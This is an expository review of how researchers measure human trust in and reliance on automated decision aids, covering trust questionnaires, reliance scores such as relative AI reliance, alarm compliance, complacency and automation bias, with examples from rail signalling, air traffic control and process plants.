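The HRI Scale Database entry *Trust in Automation* gives the scale 46 per cent because it meets six of 13 criteria for developing a questionnaire. Jian and colleagues tested words, but people using the scale rate statements, and the original paper does not explain how the words were turned into statements. It also reports no test of reliability or validity. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, a later paper by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, reports that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. Some of the wording also fits industrial equipment badly, since an operator who thinks a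 leak detector is useless may still not call it deceptive or underhanded.

Later tests of trust questionnaires have been more favourable. McGrath, Lack and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 270 Americans to read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Trust scores for good and bad performance differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. The scores also predicted people's stated willingness to follow the system better than age, education, general propensity to trust or the system's described performance did. But the systems were imaginary, and the example of the operator with three minutes to save a pump shows how much people's actions can differ from their stated willingness.

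### One dimension or two

Reversing the distrust ratings makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Suppose one operator gives every statement a 6, because the aid is usually right but has been badly wrong before. The seven trust ratings add up to 42 and the five reversed distrust ratings to 10, so the score is 52 ÷ 12, or 4.3. A colleague with no strong views, who gives four trust statements a 5 and everything else a 4, also scores 4.3.

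Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because their participants' ratings of words for the two correlated at about −0.95. This correlation is evidence about what the words mean. People can agree that "wary" and "confident" are opposites and still be confident in a machine's leak diagnoses while wary of the machine itself. Researchers have to analyse ratings of actual systems to find out whether users' attitudes form one dimension or two.

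Spain, Bustamante and Bliss did this in 2008 with 60 students who used an automated aid in a monitoring task, and found two related factors, trust and distrust. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, found the same two factors in 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with autonomous agents in US Army experiments. With distrust scores reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56, well below the 1.0 expected if they were perfect opposites. The familiarity statement fitted poorly.

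The way Wright and colleagues cleaned their data makes this result more convincing. They discarded a questionnaire as contradictory if at least three distrust answers and at least four trust answers were the same number. An operator who trusts an aid and stays wary of it could easily answer that way. The rule probably made trust and distrust look more like opposites than they were, yet two factors still appeared.

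The largest test, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. It then compared how well a one-factor and a two-factor model reproduced the pattern of answers.

| Measure of fit | Recommended | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error of approximation | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
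| Standardised root mean square residual | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Comparative fit index | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A two-factor model fits better on every measure but still misses one of the targets. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the ratings for the distrust statements and the trust statements separately.

The two factors could also come from some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Every distrust statement is negative, and every trust statement except the one on familiarity is plainly positive. Agreeing with everything raises both sets of ratings together, which could split them into two factors even if trust were a single attitude. Factor analysis of this scale alone can't rule that out. Comparisons with other ratings help a little. In one of the Army experiments, with 20 participants, trust correlated with how reliable people thought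 the agent was in all four conditions, while distrust did so in only one. Reporting two scores is safer either way, since anyone who wants the single score can still calculate it from them.

### Altered statements and shorter scales

Many researchers change the statements before using them. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI use modified versions of validated questionnaires, and they themselves replaced "system" with "AI." *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers only the Jian scale, points out that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it.

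*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) shows how the problems arise. Its 66 respondents, about half of them captains or watch officers, rated an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. The researchers dropped the familiarity statement, which is reasonable given how poorly it fits. They also replaced the original seven-point scale with a five-point one. A 3 is neutral on the new scale but leans towards disagreement on the original, so their averages can't be compared directly with those from studies that used the original. According to the paper, they reversed the six positive statements so that high scores would mean more trust. Reversing those statements would do the opposite, so either the description or the scoring is wrong.

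Trust scores in that survey did not differ between a simple encounter at sea and an ambiguous one. The assistant gave sound advice in both scenarios, so respondents had little reason to change how much they trusted it, but the questionnaire may also have been too insensitive to detect a difference.

Researchers who need a shorter questionnaire can cut the Jian scale with little loss, because its statements repeat each other. In the Army data, ratings of "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90. The usual measure of consistency between statements is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with an average correlation of r, and equally spread ratings, it is

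alpha = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Scharowski and colleagues report an alpha of 0.94 for the seven trust statements, which corresponds to an average correlation between statements of about 0.7. Three statements with that correlation would still have an alpha of 0.88. A high alpha can therefore mean that the statements in a questionnaire nearly repeat one another. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, recommends an average correlation between 0.15 and 0.50 and treats anything higher as a sign of possible redundancy.

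McGrath and colleagues made a three-statement version. Its scores varied with an AI system's trustworthiness and predicted intentions to rely on the system, much as scores on the full scale did. Other scales measure something different. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, from Porter and Fealing's (2022) *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, has statements about understanding as well as performance. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* describes a questionnaire about trust in a particular situation. People gave different ratings on it after a video of a near failure than after videos without one.

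| Instrument | Statements | What the score covers | When it is practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | Trust and distrust | After a session |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test | 9 | Understanding and performance | After a session |
| Situational trust scale for driving | 6 | Trust in one driving situation | After each situation |
| Short version of the Jian scale | 3 | Overall trust | Between tasks |
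| Single rating | 1 | Whatever the person means by trust | During a task |

A single rating is the only one of these that an operator could give after every diagnosis. A researcher can then see trust fall when the aid is wrong and watch how long it takes to recover. A questionnaire at the end of the shift would average out these changes. But with only one question, the researcher can't check whether the operator read it as intended. Asking repeatedly may also change the operator's trust, since the questions may prompt the operator to check the aid more often.

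### Whether the instruments agree

Researchers can choose from many trust questionnaires. In *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) coded 263 questionnaire items from 63 studies published since 2023. Razin and Feigh argue that the best-validated questionnaires nevertheless converge on a single model of trust, each covering part of it.

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) pooled four experiments in which 129 students used a simple flight simulator and filled in both the Jian scale and a questionnaire based on Lee and See's categories of performance, process and purpose. Scores on the two were only weakly related. The Jian trust statements predicted scores on all three parts of the other questionnaire to some extent, but the distrust statements predicted none. In one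 experiment, a harder task lowered trust on the Lee and See questionnaire but had no detectable effect on the Jian scale, so the choice of questionnaire could change a study's conclusion about workload.

Both findings could be true, because questionnaires can cover different parts of one broad attitude and still produce scores that are only weakly correlated. But a company that switches questionnaires between two surveys can't tell whether a change in the average score came from its operators or from the new questions.

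Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, offer a reason for the disagreement. They map existing measures onto a model with six components, only one of which is trust itself. The others include perceived trustworthiness, propensity to trust and the risks a person takes. The Jian scale mixes several of these. For example, "The system is dependable" is a belief about the machine, while "I can trust the system" comes closer to the attitude of trust. Behaviour comes later in the process and has to be measured separately.

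Physiological signals would avoid some problems of self-report, because the operator does not have to stop and answer questions. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to drivers. These signals would be hard to interpret in a control room, where an operator's heart may beat faster because the aid seems unreliable, because a tank is leaking or because they have just climbed the stairs. Until researchers can separate these causes, physiological signals can only supplement trust ratings.

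### Rail signallers at work

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. Balfe and colleagues instead studied railway signallers who had used the same system, Automated Route Setting, for years. It sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first, but does not show which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, but they usually leave it running and step in by setting a route first or by blocking it from a stretch of track.

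One researcher sat in four British signalling centres from 4.30 to 6 p.m. and coded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. Two observers using the method had agreed 80 per cent of the time. The 24 sessions covered eight workstations and 21 signallers, three of whom happened to be on duty twice. All 21 were men with at least five years' experience of the system.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range across sessions |
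|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with no other activity | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

The large differences appeared even between signallers at the same desk with the same trains. Nobody left a desk for three minutes or more.

Afterwards, each signaller rated 19 statements on a five-point scale. The statements covered qualities such as reliability, competence, predictability and understanding, and the last was "I trust ARS." Overall trust was neutral on average. All the signallers agreed that the system performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves. All but one still used it, which an overall trust score would not have predicted.

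To relate the answers to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers at each workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high groups for each activity. They excluded some sessions because of disruption and others because they were repeats, which left 19 people. The amount of monitoring was not linked to the answers on any statement. Signallers who intervened little gave more favourable answers on seven statements: two about understanding, and one each about feedback, predictability, reliability, faith and overall trust. Those with more quiet time found it easier to understand what the system does, and were more confident that it was right when they were unsure. Answers to the three statements about competence did not distinguish any of the groups.

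Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. By contrast, Muir and Moray (1996) report in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* that people's trust ratings in a simulated process plant depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. But the studies addressed different questions. All the signallers in Balfe and colleagues' study used the same software and agreed that it worked well on an ordinary day, so this opinion could not distinguish one group of signallers from another. If the software had been dependable in one centre and poor in another, competence might have mattered a great deal.

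The statistics don't support a firm ranking either. The comparison on intervention involved 13 people. The test statistics were 2.85 and 2.78 for the two statements about understanding and 2.43 for the one about reliability, a gap too small to show that understanding matters more. With 19 statements and three activities, there were 57 comparisons, and about three would look significant by chance. Nine were significant, so some of the links are probably real, but the results don't show which ones. One signaller also intervened far more on one smooth-running day than on another, so a single session may put a person in the wrong group.

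The direction of cause is also unclear. Signallers who understand the system may know when to leave it alone, or those who leave it alone may see it recover by itself and feel that they understand it. A centre could test this by training some signallers in how the software chooses routes, then comparing the change in their interventions with that of untrained colleagues over the same period.

### Trust that varies from place to place

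Air traffic controllers describe knowing their tools in more detail than a 19-statement questionnaire can record. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and interviewed instructors and 12 controllers. One of the controllers' tools predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. One controller said that when they wanted an aircraft to climb, at least half of the conflicts the tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another thought the tool was right about 90 per cent of the time, but remembered particular situations: "I've been caught out here before."

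Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns trust contours, by analogy with contour lines on a map. Controllers learn where the tool is dependable and where it isn't, and update that knowledge as they work. They also trade tips with colleagues, and different shift teams use the same equipment differently. The percentages are the controllers' own impressions, and a dozen interviews can't show how common such detailed knowledge is or how often it is wrong. Shared tips could spread mistaken beliefs about the tool as easily as correct ones.

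Lee and See had already described the controllers' behaviour more formally. Trust has functional specificity if a person trusts each function of a machine separately, and temporal specificity if it follows changes in the machine's ability from moment to moment. A single score can't show either. Suppose an aid diagnoses 98 per cent of leaks correctly but only 60 per cent of frozen sensors. One operator rates their trust at 5 out of 7 for both faults, while another gives 7 for leaks and 3 for frozen sensors. Both average 5, so the average doesn't show that only the second operator knows when to check the aid's diagnosis.

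An average can still be useful for comparing two versions of an aid, or the same crew before and after a software update. A plant could learn more by asking operators about each function separately, and asking again after a failure. Even then, a trust rating of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage of correct diagnoses. To judge whether the rating is too high, a researcher has to know how often the aid is right and see what the operator does when it is wrong.

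## Reliance: when following the machine is right, and how to score it

Reliance is what an operator does with the automation's output, such as following a recommendation or leaving it unchecked. Researchers can observe reliance, unlike trust, directly, but to judge whether it was appropriate they also need to know how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake are.

Asking people how much they rely on a machine is a poor substitute for observing them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often participants followed the advice.

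Parasuraman and Riley defined the standard terms in 1997. Use means that operators choose to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead them to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

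Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

Suppose that 1 per cent of an alarm system's checks coincide with a fault. The system detects 95 per cent of the faults and sounds on 5 per cent of the checks without one. This is what happens in 100,000 checks:

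| | Fault | No fault | How often the system is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Silence | 50 | 94,050 | 99.95% |

The same system is therefore usually wrong when it sounds an alarm and almost always right when it is silent. Alarm researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alarm as if the fault were real, and "reliance" for doing nothing while the system is silent. Most other research uses "reliance" for both, so "relying on silence" is a clearer phrase for the narrower meaning.

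It may still be right to respond every time to an alarm that is correct 16 per cent of the time. There are 4,950 false alarms for 950 real ones, or 5.2 to 1, so responding is worthwhile if ignoring a real fault costs more than 5.2 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Sending a field operator to check the tank costs far less than a ruined pump, so the operator should send someone. When there is no alarm, responding as if there were a hidden fault would be worthwhile only if a missed fault cost about 1,900 times as much as a needless response.

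Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people deal with such odds. In the first of four experiments, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. The system caught 80 per cent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10 to 90 per cent by changing how common bad containers were. The students knew these figures but could not check individual alarms.

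When only 10 per cent of alarms were true, the students responded to about 16 per cent of all alarms in the second half of the experiment. Few students matched their own responses to the odds, although the average makes it look as if everyone did. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

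Ignoring the alarms was the best policy for the 10 per cent group, because students lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless response. A student who ignored every alarm would be right 90 per cent of the time, while one who responded to a random tenth of them would be right 82 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). A low response rate is therefore not enough to show disuse. Ignoring these alarms would be disuse only if missing a fault were much worse than checking on a false alarm, as it is in most plants.

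Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also make people less willing to rely on an alarm's silence. Manzey and colleagues found that all their students relied on silence as long as it was right at least 86 per cent of the time, however many false alarms they had seen. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), found that false alarms did reduce reliance. They asked 72 students to find a digit in a blurry picture with the help of a cueing system, and let them give up a few points for a second look. Students who believed they were screening for cancer often took a second look after both kinds of cue when the system was prone to false alarms, even though its "no target" cue was as dependable as that of a more balanced system. Students who thought they were sorting tissue samples did this much less.

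This evidence is weak because each group had about 12 students, but high stakes are normal in a control room. A plant that reduces false alarms should therefore also record how often operators check when the system is silent, in case that changes.

### Agreement, switching and two better scores

Decision aids raise a further problem, because the operator may already have a diagnosis when the advice arrives. Researchers often report the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the aid's. They also report the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the aid's answer. Neither shows whether reliance was appropriate, because people can agree with an aid after reaching the same answer themselves, and they can switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

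Suppose an operator diagnoses 100 faults, writes down each answer, then sees the aid's diagnosis and gives a final answer. The operator and the aid are both right on 60 faults. Only the aid is right on 20, only the operator on 10, and neither on 10. In those last ten, assume that both give the same wrong answer and the operator keeps it. Three operators with these same first answers might respond to the advice as follows:

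| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the aid is right (20 faults) | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Switches when only the operator is right (10 faults) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 84% | 84% |
| Switch rate | 87% | 47% | 47% |
| Correct final diagnoses | 80 | 80 | 64 |

Operators B and C have the same agreement and switch rates, but B gets 16 more diagnoses right. Accuracy distinguishes B from C but not from A, who also scores 80 but in quite a different way.

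Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores that do separate them:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the aid's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the aid right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the aid wrong

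Operator A scores 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 for relative AI reliance and 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 for relative self-reliance. Operator B scores 0.6 and 0.8. A perfect operator would score 1 on both, while one who always followed the aid would score 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance.

Both scores leave out cases where the operator and the aid agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when the operator's first answer, the aid's answer and the operator's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the aid or on themselves. That is reasonable, but it means the scores miss cases where the aid reinforces an operator's mistake, which can be dangerous. For example, an operator who wrongly suspects a blocked inlet might stop looking for other causes because the aid reports a blocked inlet too.

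The scores are also meaningful only if the operator has some way to tell when the machine is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If a leak detector always fails when a flow meter sticks, an operator can check the meter. If the detector's errors are random and nothing else on the screen reveals them, the best policy is to always follow it if it is right more often than the operator, and otherwise never to follow it.

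*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two scores can add. Its 57 participants, who had experience with AI, judged 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The setting is not industrial, but industrial operators face a similar task when they accept or reject a machine's diagnosis. The detection system was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only its verdict, another could also consult a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the verdict.

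| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose with either kind of explanation, so a company that measured only accuracy would probably buy one of them. But the chatbot group scored barely above 0.70, which is what someone would have scored by agreeing with every verdict. When the system was wrong, people in that group gave up their own right answers nearly nine times in ten. The figures for individuals are imprecise, since each person saw only six wrong verdicts and did not get all six cases right at first.

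Other studies of explanations have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features of the case had mattered, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the overall rate, even if they get no better at spotting errors.

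### Counting the cost of each mistake

Operators A and B tie at 80 only if all mistakes are equally bad, which is seldom true in a plant. An operator who rejects a correct leak diagnosis may lose some time finding the leak by hand, while one who follows a wrong diagnosis may isolate the wrong line and let the leak grow. Suppose following wrong advice carries a penalty of 10 and rejecting right advice a penalty of 1. The ten faults that both operator and aid got wrong add the same penalty whatever the operator does, so we can leave them out.

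| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 8 | 2 | 82 |
| Operator B | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Always follows the aid | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Never follows the aid | 0 | 20 | 20 |

B is now far better than A, but an operator who ignored the aid would do better still, even though the aid is right more often than the operator (80 faults against 70). B gains from having the aid only if following wrong advice does less than six times as much harm as rejecting right advice, and A gains only if it does less than 2.25 times as much.

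Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build such costs into the measurement. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, which is 26 out of 30 for A and 14 out of 30 for B. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. They divide the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

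Suppose the plant's readings always reveal which diagnosis is right. The ideal decision-maker then follows the aid in exactly 20 of the 30 disagreements, at no cost. Someone who had to follow it 26 times, as A did, would accept at least six wrong diagnoses, at a cost of 60. A's actual cost was 82, so the remaining 22 is discrimination loss. Someone who had to follow it 14 times, as B did, would reject at least six right diagnoses, at a cost of 6. B's actual cost was 28, which again leaves 22. Choosing the wrong cases therefore cost both operators the same, and A did worse only because following too often is more expensive than following too rarely. (Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the most that could be gained from combining the person and the AI, here 20 units, so that they can compare studies.)

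A trainer can learn more from the calculation than from the two relative scores. Both operators need practice at recognising wrong advice, and A also needs to become more reluctant to switch.

Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. If an aid has a 98 per cent chance of being right and the operator has no contrary evidence, following it is a good decision, even in the two cases out of 100 where it is wrong. Most other measures would count those two cases as over-reliance.

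### How researchers score reliance in practice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, published in April, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI. They found three views of what the term means. Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Ten took the view of Schemmer and colleagues, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. The other two took the dominance view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed the result. The same behaviour can get a different label under each:

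| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
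| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |

On the traditional view, an operator who misdiagnoses a fault and gets the same wrong diagnosis from the aid counts as over-reliant, although the aid changed nothing. Two studies that define over-reliance differently could therefore report different rates from identical behaviour. The formulas also need checking, because the one for relative self-reliance in the review's appendix has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, which would give everyone a score of 1.

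A bigger problem for anyone running a plant is that 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly online crowd-workers. The tasks included judging hotel reviews, identifying birds and planning trips, and no study took place in an industrial control room. Seven studies used simulated AI advice instead of a working model. Plant operators' experience could make them better than novices at rejecting wrong advice, or years of good advice could make them less likely to check it. The 22 studies can't show which happens, because nearly all of them tested novices and most measured reliance in a single session.

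Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The helpful ones included offering a second opinion and cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think before they accept advice.

### Measuring reliance without a first answer

Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This is rarely possible in a running plant, because the aid's diagnosis usually appears on the screen with the alarm, and hiding it while the operator writes down an answer would take time that the operator may not have. The correct answer may also stay unknown. If an operator isolates a line and the level recovers, a fitter may still have to inspect the drain valve to establish whether it was leaking.

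Asking an operator for a first answer also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure, because an operator who has committed to a diagnosis has already done some of the thinking that the aid might have replaced.

Simulators avoid most of these difficulties, because an instructor can pause the simulated plant and knows what the fault is. But if an aid is wrong on 2 per cent of faults, an assessor would need about 500 faults to collect ten examples of wrong advice. Making the aid wrong more often reduces the number of faults needed, but operators who have just seen several errors are likely to check more carefully than they would at work.

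Researchers can instead record what the operator does between receiving the advice and acting on it. Verification time is how long the operator spends checking the advice against other information. The share of necessary parameters checked is a fraction:

share checked = necessary readings the operator looked at before acting ÷ readings needed to verify the advice

To confirm a leak at the drain valve, an operator might need to check the inflow, the outflow and the level. An operator who checks only the level and the inflow before closing the isolation valve has checked two of the three readings, a share of 0.67. Neither measure requires the operator to give a first answer, and researchers have used both to study people short of sleep.

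The measures work best together. An operator who spends 40 seconds on irrelevant displays has a long verification time but a share of zero. Another might open all three readings in four seconds without taking any of them in. Verification time also depends on skill, since an expert can read a trend faster than a beginner, so it is best to compare each operator with their own results on similar faults.

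Confirming a diagnosis may take three readings, but one can be enough to disprove it. For example, if the aid reports a blocked inlet and the inflow reading is high, the operator can reject the advice at once. A scorer whose list of necessary readings included all three would mark the operator down for the best response.

In later experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check the alarms in their simulated plant. In the second of these, 80 students could inspect an image of a suspect container, which took about eight seconds and stopped them from ordering supplies. Students now ignored very few alarms. Even in the group where 90 per cent of alarms were false, checking was the most common response, and students responded correctly to 98 per cent of alarms. Where 70 per cent of alarms were true, students more often acted without checking and responded correctly to only 82 per cent.

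In a third experiment, another 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure to verify an alarm, which took about 14 seconds. Checking remained the most common response in every group except the one where 90 per cent of alarms were true. A fourth experiment added another task, and the extra workload affected how the students responded. A fall in checking can therefore mean that operators are busy rather than complacent.

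Operators can also check too much. A check is worthwhile when the chance that the machine is wrong, multiplied by the loss that the check would prevent, exceeds the loss from making the check. The students were paid by points, so both sides of this comparison can be estimated for them. If 10 per cent of alarms are true, checking one instead of ignoring it prevents a mistake one time in ten. A mistake turned a gain of two points into a loss of two, so a check was worth about 0.4 points. In the first experiment, students with mostly unreliable alarms completed an order worth 1.5 points roughly every ten seconds. Eight seconds of checking therefore lost them a little over one point, nearly three times what it gained.

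Their caution would make sense in a real plant, where a missed fault can be far more serious than a delayed order. Before a plant can call an operator complacent, it therefore has to decide how much checking it wants and be able to record that checking. In the experiment, students had to open a menu to see the data, which left a log entry. Many control-room readings are always on display, so only an eye tracker would show whether an operator had checked them.

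### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

All these scores assume that the aim is for people to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Benk and Sokol (October 2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers pursue this aim, and the calibrated trust meant to produce it, far outside the settings where it makes sense. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment.

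It begins with the premise that trusting an aid is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People can also follow a fixed rule, take a small reversible step or wait. Accepting advice is a form of delegation, and calibrating trust only settles whether the aid is good enough to delegate to. An operator who can't tell a leak from a faulty sensor might do better to shut the unit down under a standing rule than to work out how far to trust the aid's diagnosis.

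Benk and Sokol's next premise is that calibration needs a fixed standard. Somebody has to know which advice was correct, and the goals, options and possible outcomes must be settled beforehand. The standard must also stay the same while the person uses the aid, although an aid can change what people believe or want.

Decision theorists call a problem that meets these conditions a small world. Its probabilities may be unknown, but someone could in principle find them. In a large world, nobody can list all the possible states and consequences. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who asks an AI tool for a route as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Because the hiker followed correct advice, the decision would count as a success on a reliance score, even though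 the hiker might have done better to wait or turn back.

The last premise is that many of the medical, law enforcement and investment decisions for which people now consult AI belong to large worlds. Experimenters often turn these into small-world decisions by supplying a fixed set of options and a right answer. Benk and Sokol conclude that calibration is the wrong general goal. They want AI tools to help people choose a strategy and work out what the decision is about, as well as pick an option.

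One could defend calibration by arguing that it only needs better mathematics, such as the framework of Guo and colleagues. Benk and Sokol correctly reply that this framework requires known payoffs and a settled problem, assumptions they dispute. But a plant can still rank operators A and B without knowing the exact payoffs. B does better whenever following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, whether twice as much or fifty times as much. The plant would need a better estimate of that ratio to decide whether B should use the aid at all.

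The best reply is that large-world decisions usually contain small-world questions. Deciding whether to keep a refinery running during an upset may involve goals and dangers that nobody has fully listed, but it also depends on questions with definite answers, such as whether the drain valve is leaking. A crew that gets this wrong will decide badly however well it has thought about strategy. If the crew relies on an automated aid for the answer, it needs to know how often the aid is right. Benk and Sokol's position is compatible with this reply. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, note that the idea came from research on industrial automation, and say they are criticizing its use as a general-purpose goal.

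Their argument matters most to plants during long upsets like the one at the Toledo refinery. An aid could diagnose each alarm correctly and a crew could earn perfect reliance scores by following each diagnosis, without anyone asking whether the unit should still be running. To catch this failure, an assessor would need scenarios in which all the advice is correct but the crew should still shut the unit down.

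## What happens when the automation fails

When automation fails, researchers use one of three terms for what went wrong. The leaking feed tank can illustrate all three.

In the first case, the plant's leak-detection software misses the leak. The operator is busy with another unit and does not compare inflow with outflow for four hours. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an omission error. If the operator should have compared the flows more often, the error also reflects complacency.

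In the second case, the software reports a blocked inlet. The operator accepts this and starts work on the inlet, although the inflow reading is high. This is a commission error. Automation bias covers both omission and commission errors.

In the third case, the software detects that it can no longer hold the tank level, sounds the alarm and hands over control in good time. But the operator has not followed the tank for hours, does not know that the inlet is already fully open, and loses control of the level, even though nobody gave or followed wrong advice. The weakness is in return-to-manual performance, which is how fast and how well a person does the task by hand after the automation stops doing it.

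The terms "complacency" and "commission error" refer to different moments. Complacency concerns how an operator checks the automation before anything has gone wrong, so an operator can be complacent for years without making an error if the automation never fails. An operator can also check everything and still make a commission error.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give the standard explanation of the first two cases in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects, and argued that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one to those that must be done manually.

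*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people with several tasks monitored the automation worst when it was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring was their only task, reliability made no difference. In eye-tracking studies, people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem.

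Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also found automation bias in both individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. However, later work on letting trainees experience a failure is more encouraging.

Their full model, in which complacency and bias result from the interaction of the person, the situation and the automation, is broad enough to fit almost any result. The narrower claim that attention is the cause is easier to test, because it predicts that people who follow wrong advice have mostly failed to take in the evidence against it. If they took it in but gave it too little weight, that would suggest poor judgement instead.

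### How much checking is enough?

Paying less attention to a machine that is nearly always right may be sensible. Some researchers say that complacency can be inferred only when an operator has missed an error, but Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular, because the missed error then both defines complacency and is supposed to result from it. The alternative is to compare how often the operator checked with how often it was best to check.

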